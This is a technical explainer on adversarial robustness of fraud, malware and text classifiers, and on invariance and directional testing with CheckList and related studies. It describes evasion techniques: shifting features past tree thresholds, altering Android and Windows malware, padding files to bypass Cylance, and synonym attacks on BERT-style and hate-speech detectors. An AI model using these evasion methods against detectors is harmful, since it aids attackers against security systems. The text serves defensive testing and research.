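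The most robust type of model also depends on the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares a neural network with kernel machines, which classify a case by its similarity to the training examples. Its attack accounts for both rules and costs. The kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank-marketing data, and the network was more robust on census data.

### Decision trees

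Many fraud models are collections of decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree uses a series of tests, such as whether feature a is at least 0.5, to sort cases into groups called leaves. Every case in a leaf gets the same output. A small change to a feature usually has no effect on the output, but a change that crosses a threshold can make it jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't be used to attack a tree or train one.

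Trees are still easy to fool, because an attacker only has to move a feature just past a threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore changes how the training algorithm chooses thresholds. The ordinary algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The robust version keeps the one that best separates them after an attacker has moved every example by up to ε.

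Suppose the bank has ten past payments and looks only at a, the unusual size of the payment:

- Honest: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.48
- Fraud: 0.52, 0.54, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90

A threshold of 0.50 sorts all ten payments correctly, so ordinary training picks it. If an attacker can shift each payment by up to 0.05, the payments at 0.48, 0.52 and 0.54 can cross the threshold, which leaves only seven correct. A threshold of 0.365, halfway between 0.25 and 0.48, misclassifies the honest payment at 0.48 even without an attack. But no payment lies within 0.05 of this threshold, so it still gets nine right under attack, and robust training picks it.

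In symbols, if S(j, η) is the quality of a split on feature j at threshold η, the algorithm chooses

max over j and η of [ min over allowed changes of S(j, η) ]

This is the tree's version of the min–max formula for neural networks, with the signs reversed because a high S is good. Here S simply counted correct answers. Real tree algorithms use other measures, such as information gain, and then it can be hard to find the worst arrangement. Each payment near the threshold can end up on either side, so 30 of them have about a billion arrangements. For boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements and keep the worst:

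1. Nobody moves (10 correct in the example).
2. Everyone near the threshold goes to the right (9 correct).
3. Everyone near it goes to the left (8 correct).
4. Everyone near it switches sides (7 correct).

The shortcut finds the true worst case here, but it won't always. The method can also use a different ε for each feature, and zero would suit account age.

On handwritten digits, the average change needed to fool the boosted trees rose from 0.072 to 0.373, on features scaled from 0 to 1, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.0%. The gains were smaller on tabular data. On web spam, the average change rose from 0.024 to 0.049, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.3%. On one biological dataset, it rose only from 0.053 to 0.062, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. These averages come from a search that can miss smaller changes. For an ordinary model that tells 2s from 6s, the search found an average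 change of 0.168, while an exact method found 0.064.

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier added attacked examples to the data as they trained each new tree. Chen and colleagues suggest that this worked poorly because boosting never revises its early trees, so the first few stay as weak as before. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests a similar idea by retraining a boosted-tree model on examples from a black-box attack. Clean accuracy fell by 0.001, but robust accuracy was still only 32% at ε = 0.167 and 7% at ε = 0.3.

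Several methods build on Chen and colleagues' work. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two of them. TREANT lets the user write rules for what the attacker can do, but it needs a slow calculation for every split. GROOT computes the worst case efficiently and lets the user set separate limits for each feature. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these with other methods on six datasets. These are their results on a sample of the IEEE-CIS payments:

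| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues, forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Chen and colleagues, boosted | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robust boosting (Andriushchenko and Hein) | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

A random forest trains its trees separately and combines their votes. TREANT is missing from the table because it did not finish within 48 hours. Of the methods listed, GROOT is the obvious choice because it is nearly as robust as the best method and trains about a thousand times faster.

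But the budget was tiny, at about 0.00015. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by giving nearly every case the more common label. The table does not show how many frauds each model caught. On census data, the ordinary forest already had 84% robust accuracy, so robust training could add almost nothing.

### Malware: changing the features or the program

A malware detector usually converts a program into a long list of numbers that record, for example, which system functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs. Changing this list directly is a feature-space attack, but the attacker still needs a program that produces the new list, and there may not be one. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call a change to the program itself a problem-space attack.

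Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, and the program must still do what it did before. The changes must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. The result must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Changing a program also tends to alter features the attacker had no interest in, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Their own attack on Android malware met the four conditions and evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

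Attacks that modify working programs are slow to generate, so training on feature changes would be convenient if it protected against them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* with a random forest that detects Windows malware. They modified 1,500 malicious files in different ways, added them to the training data, and tested the forest on working malware altered by a genetic search.

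| Added to the training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered working malware |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| Feature changes found by PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| Feature changes that obey known rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| Altered working malware | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The forest has no gradient, so PGD was run on a neural network trained on the same data. Training on the feature changes gave no real protection, and using 6,000 files instead of 1,500 made no difference. Even changes that obeyed all the known rules failed, so valid-looking feature values are not enough. The realistic attack moved files much further and in a different direction. It also took about 45 seconds per file, compared with 0.002 for PGD. The 95.24% was measured with the same attack that supplied the training examples, so it doesn't show how well the forest would resist a new one.

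On the same collection of files, all five networks in TabularBench kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, with or without adversarial training. These networks are different models from the forest, but the contrast suggests that a high score against feature changes is weak evidence of resistance to real altered malware.

In botnet detection, by contrast, training on PGD's examples worked even though none of them described possible network traffic. On one botnet, it raised accuracy against a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, as much as training on the realistic attack did. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks changed the inputs in nearly the same direction and relied most on the same feature, a count of bytes sent. Examples that take little computation to make can therefore work if they resemble real attacks. A defender can check this by making a few hundred realistic examples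 and comparing the two sets before spending more computation on realistic ones.

More recent evidence also supports training on altered malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled examples of it to the training data lowered evasion rates on both datasets tested, although many of the paper's samples fool only weaker detectors.

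### Text

An attacker can misspell a word, replace it or rewrite the whole sentence, but can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so the perturbation set for text is usually a list of permitted edits. In a word-substitution attack, a program finds the words that most influence the model and tries synonyms for them until the model's predicted label changes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues applied adversarial training to a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Training on synonym substitutions raised its accuracy under a substitution attack from 5.5% to 17.7%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.7% to 80.5%. Training on swapped characters, which take less computation to produce, raised accuracy under the same attack only to 9.3%. Synonym training helped more on offensive tweets, where it raised accuracy under attack from 11.6% to 43.2%. It also gave similar protection against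 a second synonym attack not used in training.

Adversarial training keeps a sentence's original label after the attack changes its words, but that label may no longer be correct. One substitution in the study turns "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", which is unnatural English and no longer clearly negative. In photographs, a small limit ε on changes to the pixels usually keeps the label correct, but sentences have no comparable limit. If the meaning has changed, training with the old label teaches the model to make a mistake, and the attack's reported success includes cases in which the model was right.

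*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 defences on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. In rumour detection, plain adversarial training helped little. The most effective of four attacks fooled an ordinary detector 74.95% of the time and an adversarially trained one 63.41% of the time.

Their own method relies on the attacker wanting to keep his message intact. A language model rewrites each post in several ways, the detector scores every version, and the system averages the scores. A carefully chosen misspelling or synonym is unlikely to survive the rewriting. The method reduced the worst attack's success rate to 31.91% with one detector and 19.68% with five.

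The full system adds adversarial training to the five detectors and to the component that weights their scores. The attacks it trained on succeeded 10.59% of the time, and a new attack succeeded 13.16% of the time. Removing adversarial training lowered accuracy under the new attack from 82.91% to 79.29%, but most of the improvement over an ordinary detector comes from the rewriting and the extra detectors, which make checking each post take considerably more computation. Chai and colleagues tested all the detectors on the same attacked posts in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against an attack designed for it.

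The method assumes that an attacked post means the same as the original. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, taken from earlier work, a sexist insult is replaced with "knuckleheads", and the detector no longer classifies the post as hateful. Many people would also consider the new post not hateful, which suggests that the replacement changed its meaning.

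## How invariance testing works

A bank often learns only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can't check most of its fraud model's answers as they come in. It can still check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If two payments differ only in the brand of the customer's phone, the model should give both the same answer, whether or not they are fraudulent.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed it for programs that have no test oracle, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is correct. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that the program's route is the shortest. But when every link works in both directions, the tester can swap the start and the end and run the program again.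 If the two distances differ, at least one of them is wrong.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which lets a tester check a sine program by comparing its outputs for x and π − x, without knowing the correct value of either. Metamorphic testing suits machine learning because the correct output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

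A model that is consistently wrong passes an invariance test. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measures how often this happens, using language models and labelled data. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the test groups, each made up of an input and its altered versions. The metamorphic check caught the fault in only about 10 of every 37 such groups, because a model that gets the original wrong tends to get the altered versions wrong in the same way. In another 11% of groups, the check exposed a fault that comparing the original answer with its label would have missed. Invariance tests therefore complement accuracy tests but can't replace them.

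### The test, step by step

Let T be a change that leaves the true label of an input x as it was. A model f passes the test on x if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

If the model returns a score s, the tester can set a tolerance τ and require that

|s(T(x)) − s(x)| ≤ τ

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a change T that should not matter.
2. Take a set of real inputs and make one or more altered copies of each. The inputs don't need labels.
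3. Run the model on the originals and the copies.
4. Count the pairs that break the rule, and divide by the number of pairs tested.
5. Inspect the failures to see whether the model or the test is at fault.

The last step matters because a failed pair can have several causes. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) therefore has verdicts besides pass and fail for cases that are skipped, inconclusive, outside the range in which the relation holds, or only a matter of numerical tolerance.

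For the bank's formula, s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d, the obvious T changes the device code d. Changing d by 1 changes the score by 0.3, and the bank flags scores above 0. The table shows the effect on five payments that start with d = 0. The first is the sample payment.

| Score at d = 0 | Score at d = −1 | Score at d = 1 | Does the flag change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | Yes, at d = −1 |
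| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | No |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Yes, at d = 1 |
| −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | No |

If the bank looks only at flags, two of the ten pairs (20%) fail. If it sets τ = 0.1 on the score, all ten fail. The sample payment keeps its flag but fails the score test, which is useful to know because it would lose the flag if the bank raised its threshold to 0.6. The payment with a score of 0.2 already loses its flag, so a fraudster could get it through by borrowing a phone. The payment at −0.2 gains one, so an honest customer could have a payment blocked after buying a new phone.

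The bank could also count payments instead of pairs. Two of the five have at least one failure, a rate of 40%. Both figures are correct, so testers have to report which they counted. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), which tests models of electricity grids on equivalent descriptions of the same grid, recommends treating the altered copies as repeated measurements of one case and inspecting the worst discrepancy among them. This is also sensible for security, because a fraudster needs only one version that works.

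### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned these ideas into CheckList, a method and free software for testing language-processing models. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as coping with typing errors, recognising names or understanding negation. The columns are invariance tests, directional expectation tests and minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers. For instance, a sentiment model should not call "The food is not poor" negative.

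The tester can produce many cases quickly by writing a template with gaps, which the software fills from word lists. A language model suggests words for the lists. The software can also alter existing text, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. They ran the invariance tests on unlabelled tweets to airlines. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

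| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a neutral word, such as "the", for a similar one | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

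These models are seven years old, so the figures don't describe what the companies sell today. They do show that a model can score well on accuracy and still change its answers when it shouldn't. BERT and RoBERTa got 92.7% and 94.8% of film reviews right, and both beat human accuracy on the standard benchmark for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Yet on that second task, BERT changed its answer for 4.4% of pairs when the two questions swapped places, and for 18.2% when one question had a typing error.

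To find out whether the method helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to look for faults in the BERT question model. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the templates.

| | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written per person | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Bugs worth fixing found per person | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

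People with both aids found almost three times as many bugs as those without, and most of the gain came from the list alone. The participants rated each bug's severity themselves, but a new person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals. The study is evidence for the grid, which prompts people to test things they would otherwise forget. It doesn't show that invariance tests find more bugs, because the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

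In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model thought of some 30 tests, about a quarter of them invariance tests, and had time to run about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they and their customers had already tested the product heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how many of these bugs came from invariance tests. They also list worst-case security among the problems that CheckList can't directly address. Their tests used random web addresses, whereas an attacker would try several and keep the one that worked.

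### Choosing a tolerance

CheckList counts an invariance failure only if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. A tweet whose probability moves from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore does not count as a failure.

The same rule would hide the bank's fault completely. If the bank converts its scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the payment with a score of 0.2 has a fraud probability of 0.55. Changing the device code lowers this to 0.475. The payment loses its flag, but the test records a pass because the probability has moved by only about 0.075. A shift of 0.3 in the score can never move the probability by more than that. For a security test, the bank should count every lost flag, however small the change in probability.

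Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, use a stricter rule, under which a prediction fails if the probability moves by 0.05 or more, even if the diagnosis stays the same. The sample payment fails because its probability falls from 0.69 to 0.62, but a payment with a score of 3 passes because its probability only falls from 0.953 to 0.937. The raw score falls by 0.3 in both cases, but the logistic curve is flatter at high scores, so the probability changes less. A tester who can see the raw score should therefore set the tolerance on that score.

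Failure rates are comparable only if the testers used the same rule for counting failures. A 10% failure rate in CheckList means something quite different from a 10% rate in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Is the change really irrelevant?

Wu and colleagues trained three models to predict heart disease from 13 facts about a patient and tested them on 61 patients. The models ranked patients well, with scores between 0.85 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then swapped each patient's recorded sex. Logistic regression failed this invariance test on 87% of patients, a random forest on 64% and a small neural network on 28%.

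These failures may reflect a problem with the test more than with the models. Men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so a model that takes sex into account may be right to do so. Wu and colleagues treat the test as a check on fairness, and someone may well decide that a model should ignore a patient's sex. An invariance test can enforce that decision but can't show that it is correct.

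Wu and colleagues propose several safeguards against badly chosen tests. Each test should rest on a published medical guideline, and two or three physicians should review the test, with at least 80% agreement. Testers should also compare the assumed relation with real patient data and keep the changes within plausible limits. Wu and colleagues had not yet done the physicians' review or the data comparison for the heart disease tests, so the high failure rates are preliminary.

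Whether a model should be invariant to a particular change depends on its task. Liao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (2024), contrasts surveillance software, which should recognise a person at any size in the picture, with software that grades vegetables by size.

An altered input must also be one that could occur in real data. In payment data, for example, a phone's brand is linked to its operating system and screen size. If the bank changes only the brand, it may create a phone that doesn't exist, and it will learn little about how the model treats real customers. It is better to replace all the linked fields together, for example by copying them from another customer's payment.

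### A picture instead of a single figure

A single failure rate doesn't show which changes cause the failures. Liao gives the example of an image model that performs well on rotations of less than 10 degrees and badly on larger ones. Its average performance is poor, but it may still be usable where cameras are nearly level.

Liao therefore compares every version of an input with every other version. For rotation, the test makes 31 copies of each image, turned by −15 to 15 degrees in steps of one degree. It then computes, for each pair of rotations i and j,

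δ(i, j) = √( average over all images of [s(Tᵢ(x)) − s(Tⱼ(x))]² )

where s is the model's confidence in its answer, or a signal from one of its inner layers. The results form a grid that Liao calls a variance matrix. For the bank's three device codes, using the fraud score as s, it would be:

| | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| d = 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| d = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

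The diagonal is always zero, and the differences normally grow smoothly away from it. Showing the differences as colours instead of numbers makes irregularities easy to spot. A lopsided picture means the model handles a turn to one side worse than a turn to the other. An abrupt stripe points to one change that the model handles badly, which is what an attacker would look for.

Liao shows twelve models that score similarly on the usual measure, robust accuracy under rotation, with results between 64% and 68%. Their pictures differ clearly, and three experts judged five of the models invariant and seven not.

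Because experts are expensive, Liao also trained a program to imitate them, using 80 measurements from five pictures of each model. On CIFAR-10 models, its output matched the experts' majority verdict in 91.3% of cases for rotation, 91.4% for brightness and 94.7% for size. A simple cut-off on robust accuracy matched the majority verdict in 77% to 79% of cases.

The verdicts are open to question, however, because the experts had seen how each model was trained. Under Liao's guidelines they were to reject models with a faulty training history, such as training on part of the test data. The program's success therefore partly shows that the pictures reveal how a model was trained, which is different from how often it will fail in use.

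Changes of background are harder to test because backgrounds, unlike angles, have no natural order. Liao placed objects from nine classes on 32 new backgrounds each and tested 250 models. The models averaged 91.9% accuracy on the original images, but their worst-case accuracy over the new backgrounds averaged 28.8%. The experts agreed with one another less than they had about rotation, and the program matched their majority verdict in about 80% of cases.

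### Several changes at once

A model can pass separate tests for two changes but fail when the changes are combined. Suppose the bank's formula had two irrelevant inputs, each with a weight of 0.08. Increasing either by 1 would pass at τ = 0.1, but increasing both would move the score by 0.16 and fail. In a neural network, the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. A lane-detection system might work in fog or with motion blur but fail when both are present.

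The number of combinations grows quickly. Three kinds of change with six levels of severity each, counting "none" as a level, give 6³ = 216 combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) runs only those with at most two changes, 91 in this example, and trains a second model to predict the results of the other 125.

If the changes acted independently, multiplying a model's accuracies under each change would give its accuracy under all of them together. A model that gets 90% of images right after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right after all three. Arif and colleagues use a learned predictor because changes often interact. On five image and text tasks, its estimates of average robustness were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model.

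The average matters less to a defender than the worst case, because an attacker will look for the worst combination. The predictions still help the defender choose which combinations to actually test.

### What the test finds for a defender

An invariance test is most useful for security when T is something an attacker can do cheaply. To find such changes, the bank can check who controls each of its model's inputs and how much each one costs to change. The device code is an obvious candidate, because a borrowed phone made the fraudster's attack €100 cheaper in the earlier example.

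The test needs no labels, no gradient and no search for an attack, so it works on decision trees and on a supplier's model that the bank can only query. It also suits crude attacks, such as the cropped, masked or blurred images in the phishing case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, because a tester can reproduce each change in a few lines of code.

Sometimes a feature should fail an invariance test on security grounds even though it predicts fraud. For example, one brand of phone may have been more common among last year's fraudsters. A model that uses the brand will look more accurate on last year's data, but the advantage lasts only until the fraudsters notice and switch. The bank has to decide whether a temporary gain in accuracy is worth a weakness that anyone can exploit by borrowing a different phone.

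An invariance test doesn't apply to inputs that the attacker controls and that should affect the model's output, such as the size of a payment. It also finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

### Models that are too invariant

A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues use this constant classifier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to show why invariance can't be the only goal. If the bank set all its fraud model's weights to zero, the model would pass the device test but catch no fraud.

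Excessive invariance means that a model's answer stays the same although the true label has changed. If O(x) is the label that people would give to x, the fault occurs when

f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x)

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, since the model's answer changes and the true label doesn't.

Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example with handwritten digits. Suppose a program turns every pixel above half brightness white and every other pixel black before the image reaches the model. Small changes to the pixels then rarely have any effect, so the model is very robust to them. But strokes just too faint to cross the halfway mark disappear, even if a person can see them clearly, so an image that a person reads as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

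Ordinary networks have the fault too. In an earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image network that can run backwards. Only some of the numbers inside it determine its answer. The researchers combined those numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based search found similar pictures for a standard network. These attacks could change an image by any amount, so they don't show how common the fault is when changes are small.

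In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image changes within the size limits that robust models are meant to withstand. For each of 100 handwritten digits, their program searched the training data for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then made the original as similar to that image as the limit allowed. The researchers also altered some digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

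With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images. That number rose to 37 with a budget of 0.4. For the images altered by hand, the share given a new label by the same standard was 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often various models' predictions matched the new label, using only images whose label had changed.

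| Images | Ordinary model | PGD training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | PGD training, ℓ2 2 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ change of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces images to black and white. The numbers of images were small and the ordinary model did badly, but every robust model did worse than it on every kind of altered image. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with increasing budgets, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even a budget below 0.1 made a model worse than an undefended one.

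They also tested a model with certified robustness, meaning that a mathematical proof guarantees it gives 87% of test images their original label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched them only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer won't change, and for many of these images the answer should have changed.

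Adversarial training in effect trains a model to be invariant to every change in the perturbation set, but a distance such as ℓ∞ can't separate changes that alter the correct label from changes that don't. If the perturbation budget is larger than the distance to the nearest image with a different label, the model learns to ignore a real difference. If it is smaller, the model may still be fooled by larger changes that don't affect the label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

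Such a model can still do well on test data because the data contain few awkward cases. The digits in this collection are centred and nearly black and white, so crude features predict the label. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good sign of an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits makes such shortcuts less useful. This training made robust models agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

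The usual budget for photographs is 8/255, nearly ten times smaller than 0.3, so the problem should be milder for them. Bartoldson and colleagues still found that 727 of their attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer showed the original object.

Text models can also score well on invariance tests while ignoring changes in meaning. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a small sentiment model on about 200 short reviews. The model's answer stayed the same for 100% of reviews after synonym swaps, 98.5% after typing errors and 96.5% after changes of word order. When they inserted a negation, as in "The movie was not good", the answer should have flipped but did so in only 28.5% of cases. They made the changes with simple word lists and templates, which may have left the meaning of some reviews intact, so the rate for reviews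 whose meaning was actually reversed could be higher.

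## How directional expectation testing works

A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should affect the model's output, then checks whether the output moves in the expected direction. This can reveal faults that an invariance test can't, because an invariance test uses only changes that should not matter. For example, Karanam and Bhargav's sentiment model gave the same answers after nearly every harmless change to a review, but most of its answers also stayed the same when a negation reversed the review's meaning.

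### What the test requires

Let T be a change that should raise a model's score s. The model passes the test on an input x if

s(T(x)) ≥ s(x) − τ

where τ is the tolerance. If T should lower the score, the condition is

s(T(x)) ≤ s(x) + τ

As in an invariance test, the inputs don't need true labels. The bank only has to know that a larger payment is more suspicious than a smaller one.

These conditions allow the score to stay where it is. That is often reasonable, since a payment that the model already rates as 99.9% likely to be fraud can hardly rate any higher. But it means that a fraud model with all its weights set to zero, which passes every invariance test, passes this test as well. To catch such a model, the tester has to demand some movement, by setting a minimum m above zero:

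s(T(x)) ≥ s(x) + m

The tester can also demand a particular new label, as in the negation test.

For the bank's formula, s = 2a − b + 0.5c + 0.3d, raising the unusual size of a payment by 0.1 changes the score by

2(a + 0.1) − 2a = 0.2

The other inputs cancel out, so the score rises by 0.2 for every payment, including untested ones. With m = 0.1, the formula always passes and the model with zero weights always fails. In any linear model, the sign of a weight determines the direction of the change for all inputs.

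### A fault that sampled tests can miss

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a small decision tree that makes two splits, both on a:

- a below 0.3: score −0.5
- a from 0.3 up to 0.9: score 0.6
- a of 0.9 or more: score −0.2

Training could produce the last leaf if the few very large payments in the data came from honest customers buying houses. The bank flags payments that score above 0, so it catches a fraudster whose payment has a = 0.85 but misses him if he steals more.

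To test the tree, the bank takes real payments and raises *a* by 0.1. Only payments with *a* between 0.8 and 0.9 cross the faulty threshold. If they make up 0.5% of all payments, a test on 100 payments will find no failures about 61% of the time.

A better test sweeps one feature through its whole range. *Talking Trees* (2025) describes a measure that does this on each test row, holding the other features fixed, and checks whether the prediction ever moves in the wrong direction. On the bank's tree, sweeping a single payment would find the fault. In a larger tree, the bad leaf might apply only to accounts older than 20 years, in which case the sweep would find it only if the sample included such an account.

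Sweeps can be very effective. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) used them to test models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. The ordinary boosted-tree models broke this rule on all 120 sampled site profiles, although their accuracy ranged from 74% to 84%.

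### CheckList's directional tests

Ribeiro and colleagues also used CheckList to run directional tests on the same five sentiment models. They added short phrases of praise or abuse, such as "You are lame.", to the ends of the airline tweets. A model failed if its sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates as percentages.

| Phrase added | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
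|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Negative | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Google's model rated more than a third of the tweets as clearly more positive after an insult was added. Microsoft's model handled insults well but praise badly, so testing both directions is worthwhile. Some failures on praise may be defensible, because "You are extraordinary" at the end of a complaint can be sarcasm.

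On the question-matching task, Ribeiro and colleagues ran both an invariance test and a directional test. When they changed a person's name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, and BERT failed 11.8% of the time. When they changed the name in only one question, the two should no longer have matched, and BERT failed 35.1% of the time. A model that ignored names would pass the first test and fail the second, which is a good reason to run both.

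A tolerance of 0.1 is too large for a security test, because an attacker can repeat a change. If adding one harmless phrase lowers a score by 0.08, the model passes the test, but adding six might lower the score by 0.48. For repeatable changes, the tolerance τ should be zero, apart from an allowance for rounding.

### Padding and the Cylance case

An ordinary malware detector lowers a file's maliciousness score when it finds content typical of harmless files. This improves accuracy on unaltered files, but it also lets attackers evade detection by adding such content to malware, much as spammers add words from legitimate mail.

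In July 2019, researchers showed that attackers could get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network, by appending text to the file without rewriting the malware itself. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported success with about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while the company's own tests found a 50% success rate.

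BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the technique bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

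A directional test for this weakness is easy to write. The tester takes malicious files that the detector catches, adds harmless content, and counts how often the score falls. The result depends on which content is added. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated padding Android malware with up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. Against one neural-network detector, pieces picked at random from those the detector could register enabled 76.8% of the previously detected malware to evade it. When the attacker kept only the pieces that lowered the score, the figure was 99.4%. A tester should therefore search for the most damaging additions as well as trying random ones.

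### Building the rule into the model

A monotone model has the direction built in: its score can never fall when a given feature rises, or never rise, if that is the rule. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained a malware detector f so that

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

All their features were yes-or-no questions, with the more suspicious answer coded as 1. They kept a feature if an attacker could not easily change it, or could easily change it only from 0 to 1. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept 8 of the 13 categories of features, in whole or in part.

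Incer and colleagues had to redesign some features. A program can easily open extra files but may not work if it opens fewer, so they turned the number of files opened into yes-or-no questions such as "Does it open at least 32 files?" They also reversed the coding for digital signatures, so that 1 means a program lacks a particular trusted company's signature, because an attacker can easily strip a signature but should find it hard to obtain one.

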